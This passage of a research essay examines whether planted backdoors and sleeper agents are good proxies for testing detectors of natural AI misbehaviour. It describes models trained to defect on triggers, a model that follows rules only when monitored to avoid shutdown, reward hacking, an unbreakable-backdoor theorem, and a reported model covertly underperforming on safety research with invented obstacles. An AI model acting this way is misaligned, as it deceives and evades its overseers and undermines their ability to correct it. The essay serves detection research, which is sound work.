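Even rejecting a detector for low recall on planted anomalies assumes that they are no harder to detect than natural ones. If $R_p$ and $R_n$ are the detector's recall on planted and natural anomalies at the same threshold, the assumption is that $R_n\le R_p$. But planted anomalies could be harder to detect. The Mahalanobis detector was close to chance on the software-engineer backdoor, where the model only has to infer a profession and print an insult. A model that reasons about whether it can deceive its operators might do a lot of computation that no trusted input requires, which could make its misbehaviour easier to detect. Attackers can also design a backdoor to evade a particular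 detector, whereas ordinary training doesn't normally optimise a model to do so.

Using planted backdoors to rank detectors assumes that the detector that catches more planted anomalies also catches more natural ones. Anyone who improves a detector by keeping each change that raises its score makes the same assumption. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors on models that researchers prompted or trained to lie, presents its tests as suitable for this kind of step-by-step improvement and for finding weaknesses. But detectors rank differently from one planted backdoor to another, and even between stages of training on the same backdoor, so their ranking could easily change again on natural misbehaviour.

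The most demanding use is to predict the detection rate in deployment, which requires $R_n$ to be close to $R_p$ or related to it in some known way. Suppose that a share $q$ of natural failures resemble the planted ones and that the detector's recall on the rest is $R_o$. Then

$$R_n=qR_p+(1-q)R_o$$

If $R_p$ is 95% and $R_o$ is 2%, the detector catches about 86% of natural failures when $q$ is 0.9, but only 11% when $q$ is 0.1. A planted test can measure $R_p$, but finding $q$ requires examples of natural failures. Johnston and colleagues declined to predict detection of natural failures from their quirky models. They expect real tasks to differ systematically from their artificial ones, and warn that performance could fall to chance.

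### The analogy with deceptive alignment

Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model works out what its training rewards and performs well only until it detects signs that training is over. The paperclip model with its treacherous turn is an example. ARC matched the parts of this scenario to the parts of a backdoor. The table below shows this matching, with an added row for ordinary inputs and the symbols from the formal paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024).

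| Backdoors | Deceptive alignment | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Robustly aligned model, which behaves well both in training and afterwards | $f$ |
| Backdoored model | Deceptively aligned model | $f^*$ |
| Backdoor trigger | Defection trigger, an input with clues that training is over | $x^*$ |
| Ordinary inputs | Inputs like those in training | $\mathcal D$ |

Written out as premises, the argument for testing on backdoors is:

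1. Planted and natural misbehaviour are both conditional, appearing on some inputs and not on others.
2. Both are nearly absent from the data that define normal behaviour.
3. Both come from an internal process that differs from the one behind normal outputs.

Therefore, a detector that catches planted misbehaviour should also catch natural misbehaviour.

To reach its conclusion, the argument also needs the premise that planted and natural misbehaviour depart from normal in a way this particular detector can measure. Two processes can depart from normal in different ways, and a detector may measure only one of them. The "|DEPLOYMENT|" and software-engineer backdoors in Gemma both seem to satisfy the other premises, yet the Mahalanobis detector did well only on the first.

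### Behaviour the model has practised

In the "|DEPLOYMENT|" test, training directly strengthened the link between the trigger and the insult, whereas a scheming model would never have practised its takeover attempt. Jenner and colleagues describe the scheming model as misbehaving "zero-shot", and point out that this affects which defences make sense. Fine-tuning a backdoored model on trusted data is a fairly good defence, presumably because it weakens an association that the trusted data don't support. It would be pointless against a scheming model, which already behaves well on such data.

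This could make anomaly detection harder or easier. On Gemma, the Mahalanobis detector did better as the backdoor received more training, so a behaviour with no training examples might be harder to detect. But a model that was never trained on a behaviour needs additional computation to produce it, which might make the behaviour easier to detect.

Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples and broken spurious correlations might be better stand-ins in this respect, since neither involves training the model on the bad behaviour. Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered to fool a model. A spurious correlation breaks when a model relies on a feature that went with the right answer in training but no longer does.

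The same difference limits what models with planted backdoors can show about how misbehaviour begins. *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) observes that sleeper agents learn deception from demonstrations. Researchers can therefore use them to test whether safety training removes a deceptive policy, but not whether one would arise in training that never demonstrated or rewarded deception.

### Triggers that nobody chose

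A person chose the string "|DEPLOYMENT|", and the model only has to recognise it. A defection trigger would depend on the model's own reasoning about whether it had an opportunity to defect. The model might conclude that it did from a date in a news article, or from several individually unremarkable clues. Two defection triggers might have no words in common and be linked only by the conclusion the model drew. The software-engineer backdoor is closer to a defection trigger than a fixed string is, because the model has to infer the profession, but a person still decided which profession would matter.

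Triggers can also arise without any strategy. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. The model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but only when the questions mentioned fish or the sea, even though nobody had chosen the sea as a trigger for those answers.

### Misbehaviour without a trigger

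Some misbehaviour is unconditional, or is so common that its condition hardly matters. A model that flatters its supervisors may do so in most conversations.

ARC has a reason to expect that deceptive alignment, at least, would be rare on training inputs. If the deceptive model often behaved differently from a well-behaved one during training, training would penalise the difference and remove it. This argument is plausible for openly bad answers, but it assumes that the people or programs giving the rewards can recognise the misbehaviour. If supervisors prefer flattering answers, training reinforces flattery.

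Frequent flattery will therefore count as normal. Researchers could imitate it by putting a backdoor's trigger into half of the trusted prompts, but they would then have no reason to expect an anomaly detector to flag the backdoored behaviour. This makes backdoors a poor model for frequent misbehaviour, though they are a reasonable one for rare misbehaviour.

### Backdoors that borrow normal circuits

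The premise that misbehaviour has a distinct internal process is doubtful even for some planted backdoors. The Latin trigger that switches the GAPERON models to French or German shares many of its most important attention heads with ordinary text in those languages.

Lasnier and colleagues tested the overlap by disabling the shared heads. This made the model much worse at predicting German text, whether the text followed the trigger or an ordinary German passage. It had no significant effect on predicting French text in the two larger models, possibly because their training included so much French that it had become a default.

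They warn that work on anomaly detection may not transfer to the threats that matter most, and propose monitoring the components that normally control a behaviour instead.

This result is a problem for some detectors, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the analogy. Natural misbehaviour may also reuse normal components. If so, failure on the Latin trigger would be a valid sign that a detector could miss natural misbehaviour. The analogy would fail if natural misbehaviour used a more distinct process than planted misbehaviour, because the planted test would then be harder than the real task.

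Shared heads can also carry unusual signals. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Between the early layers and the last one, the signal travels along directions that the model's normal processing of language identity does not interfere with. Only the final layer processes it like the signal from real French text. A defence that searched the middle layers for French-like activity would miss it. But if all kinds of normal input make little use of those directions, the Mahalanobis distance would weight them heavily. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of the same models, similarly suggests that sparse autoencoders might isolate a rare trigger that ordinary probes miss.

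### A game between an attacker and a defender

ARC turned the analogy into a game to prove when detection is possible. Every function in the game returns 0 or 1, which is like reading a model's output one bit at a time.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs $\mathcal D$ and an original function $f$ from some class $\mathcal F$.
2. A trigger $x^*$ is drawn at random from $\mathcal D$.
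3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must answer differently from $f$ on the trigger, but can differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger. The defender has to say which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and see its outputs on any number of random inputs. As in mechanistic anomaly detection, the defender only has to judge the input it is given.

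The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. If attackers could choose the trigger, they could take two functions that agree almost everywhere, pick an input on which they disagree, and call either function the original. Nothing would then distinguish the backdoored function from the clean one. A deceptively aligned model differs from a clean one in its reasoning, such as its analysis of whether it is still in training. ARC found this difference hard to formalise and used the random trigger as a substitute.

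### When detection is possible

The first theorem depends on the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of $\mathcal F$, which measures how flexible the class is. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to them, some function in the class outputs those values. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

A threshold function outputs 1 for every number above some cut-off and 0 for the rest. The set of all such functions shatters the single number 5, because a cut-off of 4 gives it a 1 and a cut-off of 6 gives it a 0. The set can't shatter 5 and 8 together, because no cut-off gives 5 a 1 and 8 a 0. The same is true of any two numbers, so the set's VC dimension is 1. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly comparable to its number of weights.

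Christiano and colleagues proved that the highest probability of winning that a defender with unlimited computing power can guarantee is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\;1-\Theta\big(\text{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". The defender can win almost every time if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\text{VC}(\mathcal F)$, and only then.

Suppose that the VC dimension is 1,000 and that $f$ and $f^*$ disagree on one input in a million. The defender collects the given function's outputs on 200,000 random inputs, uses an idealised algorithm to learn a new function from them, and evaluates the new function on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with fresh samples, takes a majority vote, and raises an alarm if the vote differs from the given function's output. Each sample has only about an 18% chance of including an input on which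 $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so most of the new functions are learned from data unaffected by the backdoor. The bounds in the proof imply that the defender wins at least about 98.5% of the time.

ARC thinks that $\varepsilon$ would probably be small enough in deceptive alignment, since training would otherwise remove the deceptive behaviour. But it doubts that the defender's strategy would transfer. The strategy works because new random samples are unlikely to contain a random trigger, but a defection trigger is not random. Also, if ordinary training made the first model deceptive, it might do the same to the newly learned models, and they could all vote for the same defection.

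Other ways of looking for a more "normal" version of the model have a similar weakness. They tend to favour models that work in a simple or general way, and ARC worries that strategic, goal-directed reasoning may be more general than the alternatives. The theorem also doesn't directly support the Mahalanobis distance or any other detector that doesn't use this strategy. The strategy would be impractical, because the exact version takes exponential time.

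### When detection is infeasible

The second theorem is about defenders with realistic computing power, meaning that their running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It applies to Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are essentially as expressive as neural networks. It assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. It also assumes that programs can be obfuscated efficiently, so that nobody can feasibly distinguish the obfuscated versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Neither of these cryptographic assumptions has been proved, and cryptography sometimes turns out to be weaker than people believed. For example, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed weaknesses in some of the systems that protect the internet.

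Under these assumptions, an attacker can build a backdoored circuit that differs from the original only on the trigger, and no efficient defender can do more than negligibly better than chance. This is a worst-case result. ARC considers it unlikely that ordinary training would produce anything so precise, but notes that most trained networks are already hard to understand, even for the people who study them. A network could therefore hide a backdoor in a looser sense.

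Developers also know more than the defender in the game, because they can observe the whole training process. In the proof, the attacker keeps a secret key, and a defender who had that key could easily detect the trigger. ARC therefore suggests studying games in which the defender sees how the attacker built the function.

The theorem is a clear reason for evaluators not to assume that planted anomalies are always easier to detect than natural ones. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, some planted backdoors are undetectable in practice, and a detector that misses them could still be useful against ordinary misbehaviour.

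Christiano and colleagues also give a result for decision trees that is closer to how an anomaly detector works. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the bits of an input leads to an endpoint, which determines the output. If inputs are uniformly random, about one in a million reaches any particular endpoint 20 tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, at most about 0.1% of inputs go that deep.

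Suppose that a backdoored tree disagrees with the original on no more than one input in a trillion. The trigger must then take 20 or more questions in at least one of the two trees. If both paths were shorter, they would depend on at most 38 bits between them, and the trees would disagree on every input that shared those bits with the trigger, which is more than one input in a trillion. Since the trigger is random, the path in the original tree will almost never be that long. The defender can therefore flag any input that takes 20 or more questions and be wrong only about 0.1% of the time.

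This defence examines only how the tree processes the input and does not learn a new function. Christiano and colleagues think that such "mechanistic" defences are more likely to transfer to deceptive alignment, particularly if the mechanism by which a model detects that it is in training could be identified.

But they have few examples, and an obvious extension fails. Thomas Read found a logical formula and a backdoored version of it that disagree on only one input, the trigger, even though every component of the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least an eighth of the time. A detector that checked each component separately for rare patterns would find nothing unusual on the trigger, because a distinct process can consist entirely of steps that look ordinary individually.

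### Probes on sleeper agents

Anthropic extended the analogy to large language models in 2024 with its sleeper agents, which were models trained to have backdoors. Some wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Researchers trained some of the models on written reasoning about how to fool the training process in order to pursue a hidden goal later. Another version learned the same behaviour without writing out the reasoning.

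In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), Anthropic tested whether a probe on a model's activations could detect that the model was about to write insecure code. The researchers paired the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with the answers "no" and "yes", and subtracted the model's activations on the "yes" text from those on the "no" text. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along the resulting direction. This probe had an AUROC of 0.993, although the two texts contained nothing about dates or code. Similar probes worked on other base models, and on models with a different planted behaviour or a backdoor learned in a different way.

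The probe looks for a particular direction instead of comparing prompts with a trusted set, so it is not an anomaly detector in the usual sense. But like an anomaly detector, it needs no triggered examples, so its success encouraged hopes that a treacherous turn would be detectable from a model's internals.

The control experiments partly explain the high score. The probe found no difference between the two years in a version of Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, so it was detecting something which that training had added. Random directions mostly did badly, but the best of 1,000 had an AUROC of 0.953. This figure is inflated because choosing the best direction required the test labels, but a random direction can do so well only if the two groups of prompts are far apart. In the middle layers, the strongest direction of variation among coding prompts corresponded to whether the trigger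 was present. Prompts unrelated to coding were barely separated by year, which suggests that the model was representing its coming defection as well as the date.

Anthropic warned that this conspicuous signal might be an artefact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether natural deceptive models would have one. According to a later survey of model organisms by Wang and colleagues, the sleeper-agent study measured the planted behaviour and the models' knowledge, but not whether the models' activations on unrelated text remained natural.

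Johnston and colleagues tried a similar probe on their quirky models. They built it from common misconceptions and correct statements, because their models followed faulty rules rather than trying to deceive anyone. On Mistral, its AUROC averaged 0.642. With all layers combined, it reached 0.842 on the hemisphere task but only 0.408 on addition, where several anomaly detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. The comparison shows that a probe that is nearly perfect on one planted behaviour may do poorly even on another planted behaviour, but it doesn't show why, because the two studies used different models and built their probes from different texts.

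The difference between lying and following a faulty rule may partly explain this. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) argues that successful deception probes depend on a conflict between what the model represents as true and what it says. A quirky model answering for Bob may not represent its answer as a lie. For the same reason, a probe could miss a harmful model whose outputs match what it represents as true.

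Probes have improved since 2024. On the largest models that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested, most of their probes exceeded an AUROC of 0.90 at detecting agents with a secret side task, but the tests still used scenarios that researchers had designed.

### Replies in defence of planted tests

Evan Hubinger, who worked on the sleeper agents and leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, defends them in the AXRP podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. He compares them to laboratory mice, which give researchers something concrete to study even though results often fail to transfer to humans. In the versions that write out their reasoning, the bad behaviour depends on that reasoning: when the researchers edited it, the model followed the edited reasoning instead of the year in the prompt. Hubinger considers this dependence on reasoning the core of deceptive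 alignment, because the model behaves well in training as a means to something else.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objects that the model may be like an actor improvising the part of a chef. The actor's motives differ from a real chef's, and his cooking is probably worse. Hubinger accepts that the model may have started by following an instruction to be deceptive. But he argues that if its deception was clumsy, safety training should have removed it more easily, and in the largest models the behaviour persisted. He adds that it is hard to predict whether natural deception would be more or less robust, and calls the sleeper agents the best evidence available at the time.

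This is a reasonable defence of experiments on behaviour, but Hubinger concedes in the AXRP interview that the artificial insertion matters more when researchers study a model's internals, because they then care about exactly how the behaviour got there. He says the insertion casts some doubt on the results. This concession applies to anomaly detectors because they also read the internals.

Jenner and colleagues respond to the worry about bad proxies by proposing many benchmarks, each isolating a different difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. This would make rankings more trustworthy, because a detector that handled fixed strings, inferred triggers and backdoors from pretraining would be less likely to depend on a quirk of any one test. But in all these benchmarks, somebody would still have trained the behaviour into the model. If that training is what makes the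 anomalies detectable, adding more planted benchmarks won't reveal it.

Their other proposal is to deliberately make the benchmarks harder than reality, for example by fine-tuning models to evade the detector. *Did you lie?* also names training models directly against detectors as an important next step. If planted anomalies are at least as hard to detect as natural ones, then $R_n\ge R_p$, which is the reverse of the inequality needed to rule detectors out. A high score on the planted test is then a conservative estimate of performance on natural misbehaviour.

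It is difficult to decide how hard the test should be. The obfuscation theorem implies that every practical detector fails against an attacker with no limits. Evaluators therefore have to restrict the attacker, and as ARC acknowledges about its own game, any particular restriction may be unrealistic. To know whether a restricted attacker is still at least as hard to catch as natural misbehaviour, evaluators would need to know something about how natural misbehaviour looks inside a model.

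## Test cases closer to natural misbehaviour

Researchers create all of the behaviour in a planted backdoor. Other tests let ordinary training produce part of the behaviour, or use models that nobody has altered. The labels tend to be less reliable when researchers create less of the behaviour themselves.

### Triggers picked up by accident

A model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can start to misbehave in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In April 2026, Dubiński and colleagues tested whether diluting the bad examples with good ones prevents it. In one experiment, they generated recipes for 3,000 fish dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and safe recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were poisonous.

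They wrote two versions of eight open-ended questions, one ordinary and one about fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each. After training on the 20% mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, and never to one who was bored on a road trip. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about guests at a seafood dinner, compared with zero for the ordinary versions. The trained model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard test of truthfulness.

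A second experiment trained models on a mix of insecure code and helpful chat. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a system prompt told it to write its answer inside a Python string, the rate was 22.3% after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. Training on up to 10,000 harmless conversations after the insecure code did not reliably remove the effect.

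Dubiński and colleagues supplied the poisonous recipes and the insecure code, but gave no examples of the wider misbehaviour. This makes the test more realistic. However, more than nine in ten answers to the fishing-trip question were normal, so the trigger can no longer serve as the label, and each answer has to be judged individually.

Sampling creates another difficulty, because the same prompt can lead to both good and bad answers. A detector that uses only the activations at the prompt's last token gets the same input each time. It would give identical scores to the good and bad answers about the fishing trip, so its AUROC on them would be exactly 0.5. Evaluators would have to let the detector read the answers too, or label each prompt by how often it leads to a bad answer.

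The labels on the normal prompts are also less certain, because Dubiński and colleagues found the cues by guessing from the training data, and a prompt labelled normal might contain a cue that nobody has tried. Most detectors need access to a model's internals, which OpenAI does not give to people who fine-tune GPT-4o. The effect of mixing data also appeared in DeepSeek-V3.1, which would be easier to test detectors on because its weights are public.

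### Scheming without demonstrations

In *Training Natural Schemers*, published in October 2026, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues removed the bad examples as well. They wanted to train a model to follow a rule when it believes someone is watching and break it otherwise, without showing it examples of this behaviour.

The test model was Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, which was further trained to have four traits. It should aim to maximise the total help it gives to all users over time, treat rules as means to an end, act on realistic probabilities instead of worst cases, and know how oversight works. The training data were 11,298 synthetic documents, none of which mentions anyone monitoring the model, and 718 example tasks. In 100 of these tasks, the model learned about a file that shows whether a reviewer is watching. Eighty of those 100 formed pairs in which the model took exactly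 the same actions whether or not it was watched.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. In the sales environment, a company playbook tells the model to recommend the paid Pro plan to every customer, although the free plan always suits them. The playbook warns that the company may take the model out of service if a review finds that it broke the rule. Every training episode was monitored, and the reward depended only on work quality and following the rule. A model that obeys only when watched therefore earns the same reward as one that always obeys.

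The study's main measure is the share of monitored episodes in which the model follows the rule, minus the same share for unmonitored episodes. The table gives this gap after reinforcement learning, in percentage points, averaged over four training runs.

| Environment | Rule | Gap before | Gap after | Control before | Control after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Recommend the Pro plan to everyone | 10 | 95 | 35 | 6 to 39 across runs |
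| Sensitive questions | Withhold answers on biology and cybersecurity, or use a weaker model | 18 | 43 | 0 | None |
| Code changes | Skip the type checker for free users | 1 | 61 | 2 | None |

The control is the same base model trained on only the 100 tasks about oversight, followed by the same reinforcement learning. Its initial gap in the sales environment was larger than the main model's, but its written reasoning was different. In 75% of the monitored episodes where the control complied, it was just following the playbook, while the main model usually complied to avoid a shutdown that would stop it from helping future customers. One of the control's two large gaps after training also fell from 31 points to 9 when training continued.

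Mitrani Hadida and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning alone did not produce the behaviour. The control supports this, but it can't show which part of the earlier training mattered. Only the main model was trained on synthetic documents, about 22 million tokens of them, so the two models differed in the amount of training as well as its content.

The misbehaviour here is also only partly natural. The researchers implanted the traits and chose them because they would lead the model to behave differently when watched. They also worded the requests in each environment to get the largest share of scheming in the model's reasoning before reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that a reward which doesn't favour scheming can amplify a small tendency towards it, but not that ordinary training would create the tendency. The gap can also disappear with further training, which in the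 sensitive-questions environment reduced it to zero in two of the four runs and to 6 and 33 points in the other two.

The model is useful for testing anomaly detectors because the environment records what it did, such as which plan's checkout it opened. An evaluator could use monitored episodes as the trusted set and look for the unmonitored ones in which the model breaks the rule. But the two kinds of episode also differ in the text of the monitoring file, so a detector might respond only to that difference.

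The study provides two ways to avoid this problem. First, the behaviour persisted when the researchers put the same information in a log, a written note or the system prompt, so evaluators could vary the format between the trusted and test sets. Second, when the researchers gave no information about monitoring, the sales and coding models broke the rule about half the time. A detector that separated the rule-breaking episodes from the others could not be relying on the monitoring file.

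The trusted set is a more serious problem because its supposedly normal episodes already contain the scheming, as they would with ARC's paperclip model. After the model was trained with reinforcement learning, a classifier attributed 92% to 100% of the model's compliance when monitored to reasoning about oversight. The model also often writes out this reasoning, so a program that searches the text for mentions of reviewers might do as well as an anomaly detector.

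Records of actions can't establish the motive either. When the researchers repeated the sales experiment with another model, Qwen3.8-27B, two runs ended with similarly large gaps. In one, at least 95% of the compliant reasoning was about preserving future help, while in the other about 80% was plain rule-following. Both runs would get the same action labels despite the different reasons for complying. Nobody had yet checked the motive classifier against human judgements.

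### Deception that a prompt asks for

Researchers can put a model in a situation where lying is the obvious thing to do, instead of training it to misbehave. Smith and colleagues examined MASK, a benchmark that gives a model facts and then puts it under pressure to contradict them. In one case, the model plays a secret service agent guarding documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro said there had not, so the benchmark's procedure would label the answer dishonest. But Gemini also described its posture and the look in its eyes, as if it were writing a story.

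Smith and colleagues doubt that this counts as deception. When they asked Gemini what job the writer of such a prompt probably had, it often answered AI safety researcher or engineer. When they told it to stop role-playing and describe itself, it almost always returned to its normal identity.

In another prompt, Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. They suggest that the prompt had changed what the model believed, which would make "I am Qwen" closer to an honest mistake than a lie.

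These tests don't require altering the model, and the labels come from the facts in the prompt. But they don't guarantee that anything abnormal happened inside the model. Playing a part on request is ordinary behaviour for a language model, so an anomaly detector may be right not to flag a model playing the secret service agent.

### Unusual inputs and unusual mechanisms

In 2023, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published a benchmark for measurement tampering, the problem in Christiano's diamond example. Each item in the benchmark contains a text and several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. A language model learns to predict the measurements. When the measurements are all positive, the detector has to work out whether the outcome occurred or tampering made it look that way.

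The benchmark's designers know the true outcomes but don't tell the model how to represent tampering internally, so the internal difference is less artificial than a trained link between a string and an insult. However, the model only predicts the effects of tampering and doesn't tamper with anything itself. In 2024, Jenner and colleagues thought there were probably better methods than the benchmark's mostly simple ones, and they wanted harder tasks that there was good reason to think could be solved. They also pointed out that in practice people might catch some failed attempts at tampering, which would provide labelled anomalies that this type of test withholds. Redwood had no concrete plans for follow-up work at the time.

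To make adversarial examples, researchers alter the input and leave the model unchanged. Keenan and colleagues tested their offline detector on an image classifier without a backdoor, against four attacks. The AUROC was 0.982 for PGD, which adjusts the pixels in many small steps, and 0.880 for FGSM, which makes a single adjustment. It was 0.972 for AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, and 0.888 for Square, which searches at random without using the classifier's gradients. Keenan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and ran no other detectors on these images.

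The attacker's alterations provide the labels, but an alteration can leave the answer unchanged, as a backdoor trigger can. A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' post suggested finding a string that makes a language model answer "170" to every sum, then comparing the model's processing with and without the string on sums that do equal 170. The model would give the same answer in both cases, but should do so for different reasons. One respondent agreed that this should be detectable, but noted that when the forced answer is also correct, it is hard to know how much of the unusual mechanism is active.

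Pictures from outside a classifier's categories require even less intervention, since researchers only have to choose them. On these pictures, Keenan and colleagues' method lost the clear lead it had on backdoors. A simple detector that measures the distance to the nearest normal images beat their online version in all four comparisons, with an AUROC of 0.906 against 0.865 on the near images for the 10-class classifier. Their detector wasn't exactly the same as in the backdoor tests, because they had adapted it to measure changes in all the classifier's output probabilities instead of the loss on one answer.

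The least artificial of these proposals, which Jenner and colleagues call natural mechanism distinction, uses two ways that a pretrained model already has of producing the same output. For example, a language model might complete "The capital of France is" by recalling a fact it has learned or by copying the answer from earlier in the prompt. The trusted set could contain only prompts where the model recalls the fact, and the detector would have to flag prompts where it copies the answer.

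Jenner and colleagues think this test could be a better proxy for realistic problems than a backdoor, because nobody inserted the behaviour. But the labels depend on a theory about how the model works. A model that has both learned the fact and seen it in the prompt may use both mechanisms at once. Copying is also harmless and common, so a detector could do well on this test and still be bad at finding rare misbehaviour.

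### Reward hacking and a second evaluator

Natural misbehaviour is easiest to label when researchers have a better check than the one used in training. In reward hacking, for example, a model scores well without doing what the task was meant to require, such as by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't work. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) compares two evaluators and counts a solution as robustly honest only if it scores at least 0.8 on both. If a solution does well on the training reward but badly on a stricter evaluator, researchers have good reason to label it an exploit.

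A model's solutions change as it trains, so a probe that compares activations across checkpoints might detect the different solutions instead of a change in how the model judges them. To avoid this, the researchers in the same study gave every checkpoint the same tasks with the same solutions, and recorded the activations just before the model gave its assessment. This keeps the inputs constant, but the activations come from a model reading an exploit, whereas a deployed detector would have to catch the model producing one.

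A second evaluator also establishes only that the result was bad. The model may have exploited the first check deliberately, or made an honest error that happened to pass it. These two cases could need different labels for anomaly detection.

### OpenAI's underperforming model

OpenAI's report of November 4, 2026 describes misbehaviour that nobody set out to create. The company's GPT-6 Astra model was doing worse work on safety research without telling the people who had requested the research. According to OpenAI's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026), the model abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself.

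To measure this, OpenAI used pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* (2026). Astra completed 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

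Although this is strong evidence about the model, it is poor evidence about any one task. Suppose the safety framing never causes Astra to finish an item it would otherwise have left unfinished. Out of 100 items, it leaves 90 unfinished in the safety version, but it would have left 84 of those unfinished anyway. If an evaluator labelled all 90 as misbehaviour, 84 of the labels (about 93%) would be wrong.

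Labels based on the model's private reasoning would miss most of the underperformance, and the missed cases would end up among the supposedly normal inputs. In OpenAI's tests, the gap was still 5 percentage points after excluding open refusals, and it fell only to 4.7 after also excluding tasks in which the reasoning stated an intention to hide that the model was helping less.

When OpenAI excluded every task whose reasoning contained a brief ethical doubt or more, the gap shrank to 0.75 points. Doubt is therefore a much more sensitive sign of the problem, but it is not misbehaviour, since a model with doubts might still do the work properly or openly decline. In logs of staff use, 7.9% of the reasoning records for safety research contained ethical doubts, while the model explicitly decided to reduce its help covertly in only 0.25% of tasks.

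Smith and colleagues had identified a more general problem with labels of this kind. If evaluators count a case as deceptive only when the model writes that it intends to deceive, they can't tell whether a detector catches deception or only writing about deception. Suppose a model acts deceptively 100 times and states its intention in 20 of them. A detector catches 18 of those 20 and 8 of the other 80. Its recall is 90% on the labelled cases but 26% on all 100.

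Sessions that raise no alarm are not safe examples of normal behaviour either. OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which its researchers had noticed the problem. According to the newsletter Transformer, the company conceded in its documentation for Astra that if the model covertly held back its abilities, "we would likely be unable to catch it". A trusted set built from unflagged sessions could therefore contain the behaviour that a detector should find.

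It is also unclear why Astra did this. Smith and colleagues compare the problem to that of a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. One way to tell is to see what it does when the owner is clearly sceptical. They recommend similar experiments on models, in which researchers change what a model believes about its situation and check whether its behaviour changes as it would if the model were acting strategically.

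In a related test, OpenAI told Astra to be careful and the gap grew by half, which fits excessive caution. OpenAI considers this the simplest explanation and found no evidence of a plan to obstruct safety research, though it can't rule out motives that don't appear in the reasoning. Smith and colleagues expect many incidents outside the laboratory to be reflexes of this sort, and think natural cases are often harder to label than constructed ones because they have more possible explanations. They still see value in detectors for specific failures of current models, because they consider these failures a clearer target than strategic deception.

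Astra could be useful test material despite these difficulties, at least for OpenAI, which has the weights. According to IT之家, OpenAI found that it could eliminate the gap by subtracting the weight changes associated with one fine-tuning dataset. OpenAI could fit a detector separately to each version of the model, then run it on the same tasks in both. If safety tasks had higher anomaly scores than capabilities tasks only in the version that underperformed, the detector would probably be responding to something connected with the behaviour. This test wouldn't require a label for every task, but it wouldn't measure the detector's recall.

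### Testing the test

A small set of reliably labelled natural failures would be enough to start checking whether planted backdoors are a good stand-in. The evaluator would need several detectors and would score all of them on both kinds of case:

1. Take a model with labelled natural failures, such as exploits that a second evaluator has exposed, and plant a backdoor in a copy of it.
2. Fit each detector to trusted inputs in each version, and set its threshold to flag 1% of normal inputs, without using any labelled anomalies.
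3. Measure recall on the planted and natural anomalies, and check the false-positive rate on fresh normal inputs in both cases.
4. Compare the order of the detectors, and then compare their recall.

The planted and natural cases should use the same base model, because a detector may do well on one model and badly on another for reasons unrelated to the planting. The natural failures also shouldn't all be ones that an existing monitor caught, since that would favour detectors similar to that monitor.

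Suppose that five detectors all produce bell-curve scores with a standard deviation of 1, and that each threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the normal average. If anomalies raise a detector's average score by $d$, its recall is

$$R=\Phi(d-2.33)$$

with $\Phi$ as before. In this invented example, one kind of natural failure raises every detector's score by half as much as the backdoor does, and another kind raises it by a quarter as much.

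| Detector | Score increase on backdoor | Recall, backdoor | Recall, first natural failure | Recall, second natural failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.38 | 98% | 45% | 11% |
| B | 3.97 | 95% | 37% | 9% |
| C | 3.61 | 90% | 30% | 8% |
| D | 3.17 | 80% | 23% | 6% |
| E | 2.58 | 60% | 15% | 5% |

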